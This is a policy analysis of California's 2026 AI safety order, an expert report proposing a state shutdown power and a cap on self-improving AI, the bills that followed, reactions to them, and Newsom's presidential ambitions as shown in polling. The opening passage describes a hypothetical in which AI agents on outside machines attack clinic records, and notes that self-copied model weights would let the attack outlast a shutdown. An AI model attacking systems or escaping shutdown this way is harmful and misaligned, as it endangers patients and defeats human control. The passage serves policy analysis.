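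Under the 48-hour rule, Halden's report isn't due until Thursday morning. If nobody had died or was about to die, the state might know nothing until then. But the verifier calls the emergency office at 9 a.m. The office hears Halden's objections by phone an hour later and orders a shutdown at noon, finding that clinics without patient records are an immediate danger to health. Halden and its cloud partners run the shutdown they have rehearsed. The programs remain on the outside machines, but the attack stops because they can no longer use the model that directs them.

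The shutdown also does harm. Doctors elsewhere who used the model to write up their notes go back to typing them, and thousands of businesses lose a service they paid for. If Halden earns $20 million a day and waits the full 15 days for its hearing, it loses $300 million. If the managers were right that they could find the accounts by evening, most of that loss was unnecessary. A law for AI should therefore give the company a hearing within a day or two and end the order automatically unless the state renews it.

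The result would also be different if the agents had copied the model itself to the outside machines. Halden could obey the order within a minute, but the attack would continue until investigators found the machines and got their owners, possibly in several countries, to disconnect them.

### How people reacted

*Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) repeats favourable comments that the governor's office gathered from safety advocates. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project urged Newsom and the Legislature to put the recommendations into law now. Jay Shooster of Citizen Safe AI thought Newsom could become "one of the most important people in history" if he managed it. A governor's office does not usually publish criticism of its own report, so the praise is weak evidence of what the whole field thought.

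Some of the supporters also had a stake in the plan. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of frontier AI, urged Newsom to call a special session or use the powers he already had. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded Fathom, the nonprofit that had sponsored SB 813, called the report a detailed roadmap for independent oversight. Both have spent years on this subject and may well be right, but compulsory audits would put their ideas at the centre of AI regulation.

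Reich, one of the four experts, complained that the cafeteria at a frontier AI developer gets more oversight than the models do. A California health inspector enforces standards that the cafeteria did not write, and can close it immediately over an imminent hazard, with a hearing afterwards. The November report proposes much the same arrangement for AI. But unlike health inspectors, who know what a dirty kitchen looks like, AI researchers still disagree about how to recognise a dangerous model.

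Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, said the company was "encouraged" to see the report move the conversation forward on subjects such as independent evaluation. He did not commit the company to supporting a state shutdown power or a cap. Cuéllar co-led the expert group whose 2025 report led to SB 53. He also co-wrote, with 12 others, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The study, published eight days before the November report, treats California's choices in carrying out SB 53 as important for AI governance around the world.

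OpenAI's policy paper gives some idea of where the company and the report agree, though it was not a response to the report. OpenAI supports independent assessments and stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release. It also wants "harmonized frameworks", which would be hard to reconcile with a separate California baseline unless other states adopted the same one. On pacing, OpenAI favours collective action by the labs, with governments helping through incentives, monitoring and coordination. A state cap on self-improvement would give government a much larger role. OpenAI promises detailed proposals on pacing later, so its position could still change.

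The November report partly addresses the trade association BSA's earlier objection that California was building a separate system, because it ties the state's standards to national and international ones. It also makes the objection more important, because a mismatch with an international standard would matter little to companies under a voluntary scheme but could mean two sets of tests under a compulsory one. With a revocable licence, the state would at least have to specify the qualifications for verifiers, which BSA had found too vague.

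A shutdown power raises a serious civil liberties objection, because people use AI models to read, write and look things up, and switching one off also stops a great deal of lawful speech. In 2023 a federal judge blocked Montana's ban on TikTok, partly because it probably violated the First Amendment. California could reply that its shutdown would be temporary and would depend on what a model was doing to other people's systems, regardless of what its users were saying. That reply works only if the law defines an emergency narrowly. If the law covered any model that officials considered dangerous, a governor might use it against one whose answers he disliked, much as critics accused Trump of punishing Anthropic over a contract dispute.

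### From recommendation to law

The Legislature elected in November met for the first time on 7 December, and members could introduce bills from that day. The week before, Newsom had said that four lawmakers had drafted bills that drew on the report. He did not name them, but *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (Wolffe, 2026) points to proposals by two Democratic state senators, Josh Becker and Jerry McNerney.

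Senator Josh Becker, who represents part of Silicon Valley, proposed a bill to pace AI development. In *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*, dated 4 December, he promised transparency, accountability and safeguards against rapidly escalating capabilities. He had announced the legislation on 20 October, four weeks before the report, so he cannot have taken the whole idea from it. In early September, a group of state lawmakers, including Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, had already asked the leading companies for an independently verified agreement to slow down until safety research caught up. A statute would not require the companies to agree, though California's would cover only companies within the state's jurisdiction.

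On the day Newsom signed Sen. Jerry McNerney's SB 813, the senator's office said the bill carried out a main recommendation of the governor's earlier expert panel. McNerney would set safety standards and make evaluations mandatory, neither of which SB 813 does.

On 7 December a state senator introduced two bills, according to KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The bills would create safety standards, strengthen human oversight, require emergency shutdown plans and place a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. The moratorium goes further than the power to impose a cap in the November report, because it would apply without a further decision by an official. But companies could wait for it to expire, and lawmakers would have to decide what should replace it.

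Newsom will almost certainly not sign any of these bills. In a regular session, California's constitution normally bars a committee from hearing a bill until the 31st day after its introduction. A committee could not hear a bill introduced on 7 December until 7 January, a few days after he leaves office. A house can waive the wait by a three-quarters vote, but both houses would then have to pass the bill over Christmas.

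Newsom said in San Francisco on 1 December that he would ideally like the legislation to pass in a special session so that it could take effect immediately. A special session avoids the 31-day wait, but under the state constitution its laws normally take effect on the 91st day after it ends. If one closed on 1 March, its laws would start on 31 May. To take effect immediately, a bill needs an urgency clause and a two-thirds vote in both houses, and the Legislature can pass such a bill in a regular session too. Democrats held more than two thirds of the seats in the outgoing Legislature. They might also need a two-thirds vote for the surcharge on audits, because California law treats many charges of that kind as taxes.

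Even a special session takes weeks to produce a law. Newsom opened one in December 2022 on oil company profits and signed the resulting law sixteen weeks later. A simpler session, opened in December 2024 to fund lawsuits against the Trump administration, took more than nine weeks. When he spoke in San Francisco, Newsom had about five weeks left in office, and Wolffe judged it more likely that Newsom's successor would call any session on AI.

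That successor is Xavier Becerra, a Democrat who had been California's attorney general and then Biden's health secretary. During his campaign he supported money for CalCompute. He called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to move quickly with the Legislature. He listed his priorities as robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". The list leaves out the cap on self-improvement, the recommendation that would most directly restrict what AI companies build. The omission may only reflect the length of a press statement, but it means he could drop the cap without breaking a promise.

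Becerra had not committed to a special session, and his spokesman did not immediately answer Wolffe's question about one. In a regular session the bills could take until the autumn of 2027, which would give companies several months to argue for changes. Two years earlier, legislators had removed mandatory audits from SB 53 to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The case for audits is stronger after the summer's incidents, but the companies that might oppose them have much more money than they had then.

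Newsom said at the San Francisco event that he planned to issue another executive order the following week, "amplifying" the lawmakers' bills and telling agencies to speed up their administrative work so they could start as soon as the bills passed. Asked whether he was trying to influence the next administration, he said he was doing his job of leading his own.

Before a law exists, agencies can usefully draft rules, talk to possible verifiers and work out how many people they need to hire. They cannot adopt binding rules under powers the Legislature has not yet given them, and some of the drafts will be wasted if lawmakers change the bills. Becerra could also cancel the order on his first day, though that would be odd, since he says he wants the laws it prepares for. Newsom had apparently not issued the order by 7 December, the first day of the week he had named.

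## How far the order was a campaign move

Curi linked the order to the next presidential race on 18 September 2026, a few hours after Newsom issued it. She called him a presumptive candidate who was "getting louder on AI". Other Democrats with national profiles had spent the week making their positions clear, and she wrote that Newsom "wasn't going to sit this one out".

Curi described when Newsom acted and how he presented the order. She did not argue that he issued it because he wanted to be president, and she pointed out that he had signed his first AI order in 2023. The claim about his motive would be true only if a governor with the same record, facing the same incidents but with no interest in the White House, would not have issued such an order that autumn.

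### The pledge to Harris

On Monday 14 September, four days before the order, CNN released the first clip of an interview in which Newsom said he might not run for president. Jake Tapper, who conducted the interview, gives a longer account in ABC7 San Francisco's *Newsom says he won't run for president if Kamala Harris runs* (2026). Newsom told him, "I wouldn't run if she ran."

Newsom and Harris both rose through San Francisco politics but have never run against each other. In 2003 the city's voters elected Newsom mayor and Harris district attorney, and the two have since shared mentors, advisers and donors, according to 凤凰网's *哈里斯与纽森暗中较劲，“就像两只彼此防备的猫”* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report.

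Newsom called a contest between them "mutual assured destruction". He expected them to fight over the same supporters while everyone else enjoyed it. Democratic primary rules make splitting the vote a serious worry. The party has awarded delegates in proportion to votes, but only to candidates who win at least 15%. Two Californians with 14% each in a state would win no statewide delegates, while one with 28% would win a large share. The danger grows with the number of candidates. In June, *The Democratic Party braces for its messiest presidential primary in decades* (Roarty, Schneider and Wright, 2026) reported that more than 20 might run.

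Several people doubted that Newsom was simply being gracious when he promised to stand aside for Harris. In *Gavin Claims He Will Bow Out of Presidential Race If Kamala Runs*, Barmann (2026) found the promise hard to take at face value from a man who had seemed to be running for president for half his life. In the conversation where Newsom made the promise, Tapper put to him the main argument against Harris, that she dropped out of one presidential race before the first vote and lost the next. "Pretty good one, actually," Newsom replied, and added that it was "objectively true". According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* article, some people saw the promise as manoeuvring against a rival.

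Spencer (2026), in *Gavin Newsom Accused of 'Messing with Kamala Harris' Head'*, repeats a former Harris adviser's suspicion that Newsom was "getting in her head". This is weak evidence, because the adviser spoke anonymously to the *Daily Mail* and a celebrity gossip site repeated the remark. But Newsom would lose nothing by the promise if Harris stayed out of the race. Otterbein (2026), in *Many ex-aides to Harris betting against a 2028 run*, surveyed eight of her former aides and advisers in the week of the order. Five thought she probably wouldn't run, two called it a coin-flip and one thought she probably would. Some former aides admitted that they might be predicting what they hoped for, because they doubted she could win.

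Newsom has kept this promise before. Somasundaram (2026), in a *Washington Post* article that another site reprinted as *Newsom threatens he won't run for president if Kammy does*, recalls that Newsom also made it in 2024, when Democrats were pressing President Biden to withdraw. Newsom then endorsed Harris before she became the nominee. The promise was easier to keep then, because most of the party united behind her within days and an open contest would have left him about a month to organise a campaign.

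Even if Newsom's promise was sincere, he could still have had a campaign motive for the order. His candidacy depended on Harris's decision, which he could not know in September, so he still had to be ready to run. Harris also published her call to slow AI development on the day CNN released the clip. As a private citizen she could only urge others to act, while Newsom could sign an order. In the interview he had said that a candidate must "meet the moment" and ask whether he represents its spirit. He was talking about whether to run, not about AI, but by that Friday AI was the subject other contenders were talking about.

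### The race in late 2026

Newsom had been acting like a candidate since long before the September alarm. He published a memoir in February 2026 and promoted it as far away as New York, South Carolina and Georgia, according to 凤凰网. His political committee, which bought copies for supporters, spent $1.6 million in the week the book came out. By the third week of September he had also taken a political tour through Alabama, North Carolina and South Carolina. South Carolina got the most attention because it is scheduled to hold the first Democratic primary of 2028, according to Spencer. Representative Jim Clyburn, the state's most influential Democrat, met Newsom and said he felt "good about his chances".

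Before the midterms, Newsom, Harris and Buttigieg were the early front-runners in a CNN poll, although most Americans had not settled on anyone (Wolf, 2026, *Democrats are most excited to support three candidates for 2028*). After the midterms, Newsom's position looked weaker. He came fifth when respondents chose from a list in both an Emerson College survey of 1,000 voters (Mumford, 2026, *National Poll*) and a survey by the pollster Verasight (Political Wire, 2026, *No Clear Leaders in 2028 Field*).

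| Poll | Dates | Sample | Harris | Ocasio-Cortez | Buttigieg | Ossoff | Newsom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerson, from a list | 14–16 November | 499 Democratic primary voters | 16% | 15% | 14% | 17% | 11% |
| Emerson, without a list | 14–16 November | 499 Democratic primary voters | 6% | 12% | 6% | 17% | 8% |
| Verasight, from a list | 11–13 November | Probably about 1,400 people of all parties | 18% | 17% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

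Emerson's sample size of 499 comes from *2028 Democratic primary polls* (2026), a page on the poll-collecting site Sondagio. With a sample that small, each percentage could easily be off by about four points, so Emerson's order of the top four means very little. Verasight's sample size of about 1,400 is an estimate based on its published margin of error of 2.6 points. The Democrats in that sample would be a smaller group, with a wider margin of error.

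Many people who pick a name from a list had no candidate in mind beforehand. Harris's support fell from 16% to 6% when Emerson's respondents had to name someone themselves, while Newsom's fell only from 11% to 8%, so his smaller following may be firmer than hers. But unprompted answers depend heavily on how a pollster collects them. In the Verasight survey, no one reached 7.5% without a list, and nearly half of Democrats named nobody (Morris 2026, *Poll*). Ossoff's 17% in the Emerson poll is too far above that to be chance, so the pollsters probably reached different kinds of people or treated blank answers differently.

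Newsom did better in averages that covered a longer period. On 16 November, Sondagio's average of the latest survey from each of 13 pollsters had Harris at 20% and Newsom at 13%. Some of those surveys were older, so the average would have been slow to reflect a change after the midterms. Rasmussen Reports' *Harris Still Leads 2028 Democratic Primary Field*, dated 20 November, also put Harris first and showed Buttigieg and Ossoff gaining.

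Ossoff, who led the Emerson poll, said in an October debate, "I have zero interest in running for president" (Mesa, 2026, *What Jon Ossoff has said about 2028*). If he and Harris both stayed out, more than a quarter of the Democrats who chose from Verasight's list would need another candidate. Newsom could poll fifth in November and still have a reasonable path to the nomination.

None of these polls suggests that the order helped Newsom. Mesa writes that Emerson had him ahead of Ossoff's 13% in July and at 11% by November. The fall is small enough to be chance, but there was no surge. Sondagio compared polls by the same firms before and after Newsom's promise to Harris and found no candidate whose support had moved the same way in all of them. The order came four days after that promise, so a large and lasting gain from the order should have appeared in many of the same comparisons. The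 order could still have been a campaign move, because the lack of a gain does not show what Newsom hoped for.

### What AI offered a contender

Supporting AI rules is safe for a Democrat because voters in both parties want them. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of American adults, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans, wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Gallup conducted the survey more than a year before the Hugging Face breach.

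Such broad agreement also makes AI safety a poor way to stand out in a primary. Harris, Buttigieg, Pritzker, Murphy and Khanna all called for regulation within a week of Coxon's resignation, and few Democratic voters would have objected to any of their statements. Newsom had an advantage over most of them because he was in office and could act, but so could Pritzker, who had already signed a law requiring audits.

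Voters can also want a rule without basing their vote for president on it. Mumford reports that 37% of voters in the November Emerson survey, who could name several top priorities for Congress in 2027, included regulating the AI industry. More named the cost of living (57%), ending the war in Iran (49%), banning members of Congress from trading stocks (49%) and health care (45%). Of the six issues in the survey, only investigating the Trump administration ranked lower. Still, 37% is high for a subject that barely featured in the 2024 campaign.

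Data centres were probably the better issue for winning votes. *July 2026 National Poll* (Mumford, 2026) reported that opposition to them crossed party lines and was still growing. A data centre, unlike a runaway model, can raise people's electricity bills or occupy a field at the edge of town. Curi wrote that politicians in both parties were using anger over data centres against their opponents, including in the races for governor in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin.

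Newsom's order did nothing about data centres. If he had designed it mainly to win votes, he would have had good reason to include them, perhaps by promising to protect households from higher bills. He may also have left them out for political reasons, since the subject sets construction unions against environmentalists and he needs both. But the omission was cautious for an order supposedly written to impress primary voters, and it left Ocasio-Cortez and others free to use the anger over data centres.

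AI companies and investors complicated the politics of AI by funding both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes a patchwork of state AI rules, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Meta put $20 million into a committee for California's state elections. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. This money was for the midterms, and a presidential race will probably attract more.

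A contender who proposes strict rules therefore risks facing tens of millions of dollars in hostile advertising, though he might attract some money from the other side. One who says nothing avoids the advertising but has no answer for worried voters. Newsom's order took a middle course by accelerating two laws that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed and asking for advice on tougher ones that they had not. This suited a Californian who needed technology donors, some of whom were looking for a candidate. Otterbein reports that a few of Harris's former donors were already signalling support for Newsom or for Wes Moore of Maryland. The order still carried risk, because nobody could be sure in September how strict the advice would be, and the November report contained proposals that many investors in AI would dislike.

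The midterms gave contenders another reason to take AI seriously. Beeton concluded that AI regulation and data centres had mattered more in the elections than most people expected in September. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, but they were running against a president with a 37% approval rating, so the result alone is weak evidence of AI's influence.

Ossoff gained more from the midterms than any other possible candidate, and AI does not seem to have been the reason. Mesa attributes his rise to winning by about 18 points in a state Trump had won, with support from white voters without college degrees and in heavily Latino areas. Democratic voters told Verasight they wanted someone young, authentic and strong on the economy. By late 2026 a serious contender needed a position on AI, but there was little sign that the issue would decide the nomination.

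### The timing and the tone

Newsom's office announced the order in the language of a national campaign. "With Donald Trump and Congress asleep at the wheel," his office wrote, Newsom was once again taking the lead on AI safety "for all Americans". State agencies serve Californians, and they could carry out the order without any mention of the president. The signed text is milder. In its preamble, Newsom criticizes only "inaction by Congress" before turning to the state's achievements, which he calls "first-in-the-nation" at least three times.

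The tone is limited evidence of a campaign motive, because Newsom used it for nearly everything. Somasundaram notes that he had attracted great interest, especially in 2025, by mocking and confronting Trump. Governors with no plans to run for president also often attack presidents of the other party. And the complaint was relevant to the order, since Newsom acted partly because Congress had not. But he didn't need to compare the president to a sleeping driver to make that point.

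The choice of subjects also suggests that Newsom was addressing a national audience. Curi noted that the order covered independent auditors and kill switches, both of which Washington had been debating that week. Senator Kennedy's kill switch bill failed on Wednesday, and Newsom's order appeared on Friday. The order also contained several less dramatic requests, but the announcement's headline used the term "kill switch".

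Newsom had reacted just as quickly nine days earlier. He had until the end of the month to decide on SB 813 and AB 1405, but he signed them the day after Coxon's post and called on the Trump administration to "get off the sidelines". Beeton describes how other contenders had answered Coxon, then introduces Newsom's response with the words "Not to be outdone". If Newsom wanted attention, he did not get much. His post about the laws had about 80,000 views when Beeton reproduced it, a tiny fraction of what Coxon's had.

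In November Newsom promoted the recommendations in Washington, although only legislators in Sacramento could turn them into California law. A visit to the capital raises a candidate's profile, but it could also help the policy, because Newsom wanted federal rules and members of Congress were rewriting their bills at the time. His motives are hard to judge throughout the episode because someone who sincerely wants national AI regulation would often do the same things as someone who wants to be president.

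The 16 November deadline for the advice also fits both readings. It fell thirteen days after the midterms, when the presidential race unofficially began and Newsom had to decide whether to join it. It also fell three weeks before the new Legislature met on 7 December, which gave lawmakers time to draft bills from the recommendations. A much earlier deadline would have rushed the experts, and a much later one would have left Newsom no time to use their work. He had an administrative reason to act in September, since an order in early October would have left less time to prepare for the same deadline, but he did not have to act on that particular Friday to meet the schedule.

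The news explains the order's timing better. By 18 September the alarm was ten days old, Trump had called the danger a hoax, and every other leading contender with a position on AI had stated it. Any governor might want to act while people are paying attention, but a likely presidential candidate had more to gain from that attention and more to lose by staying silent. The race therefore probably influenced the timing, and very likely the tone.

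### Whether Newsom would have acted without a race

Much of the order deals with matters that any governor would have faced. The Legislature had passed SB 813 and AB 1405 before Coxon resigned, and state agencies would have had to carry them out no matter which governor signed them. Few primary voters will hear about a registry of AI auditors, and an order written only to appeal to them could have left it out.

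The summer's events were also serious enough that politicians who were not running for president responded, including the attorneys general who pressed OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and most of the officials who answered Coxon. The order's preamble mentions another danger, apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to make biological weapons. Given how other politicians reacted, it is plausible that a California governor without presidential ambitions would have acted too, especially with the two largest AI start-ups based in his state.

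Newsom's record on AI since 2023 is only limited evidence that the September order wasn't a campaign move. He had already issued two AI orders in 2026, on state purchasing and on the workforce, so his interest in the subject clearly predated September. But people had been discussing him as a possible president throughout those years. One would expect such a record from a governor committed to the issue, but also from an ambitious one who saw early that it would grow.

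Ambition alone cannot explain Newsom's decision. He was already a national figure in September 2024, when he vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. Two years later he asked how to require the same thing. His interest in higher office had changed little by then, but public opinion and the evidence about AI agents had both shifted. It is harder to say which change persuaded him, because the incidents that strengthened the evidence also frightened voters.

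The best argument for the larger claim is that Newsom passed over stronger steps. If he had acted only because of the danger, he might have called a special session in September or made a working shutoff a condition of selling AI to the state. Either step could have led to real duties for companies. Instead he chose one that produced a striking headline and put no burden on the companies. In mid-September he said he might call a special session, and in early December he was still describing one as the ideal. This pattern fits a politician who wanted to look tough without fighting the industry.

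Newsom had reasonable grounds for asking experts first. Legislators called back in September would have had no kill switch bill to pass, and he did not yet know how such a switch should work. He had taken the same approach to AI since his 2024 veto, and it had led to a law in 2025. The experts then recommended stricter measures than he had asked about. If he had wanted only a headline, he already had one on 18 September and could have accepted a vague report in November.

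His expiring term gave him another motive, which need not have involved the presidency. With about fifteen weeks left and the regular session over, an order was the quickest way to influence what California did next, and departing governors often try to settle policy before a successor arrives. When someone suggested on 1 December that he was doing this with a further AI order he was planning, Newsom "bristled", Wolffe reports, and replied that he was leading his own administration. The same suggestion could be made about the September order, whose main deadlines fall under the next governor. Both orders would influence that governor's work whether or not Newsom intended it. Even if he wanted only to shape state policy, he could later campaign for president on the results.

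Governor-elect Xavier Becerra provides the nearest thing to a test of whether the 2028 race explains the order. He has just won a four-year term and is not among the contenders for president, but he faces the same companies, Legislature and worried public. The laws he promised in November cover most of what Newsom had asked about in September. The comparison is imperfect, because Becerra could build on a finished report and it is easier to praise a popular proposal than to commission one. His promise also requires nothing of him until a bill reaches his desk. But if a governor who isn't running for president wants much the same policy, the race is not needed to explain why Newsom wanted it. The race explains Newsom's attack on Trump and his choice of week much better than his decision to act.
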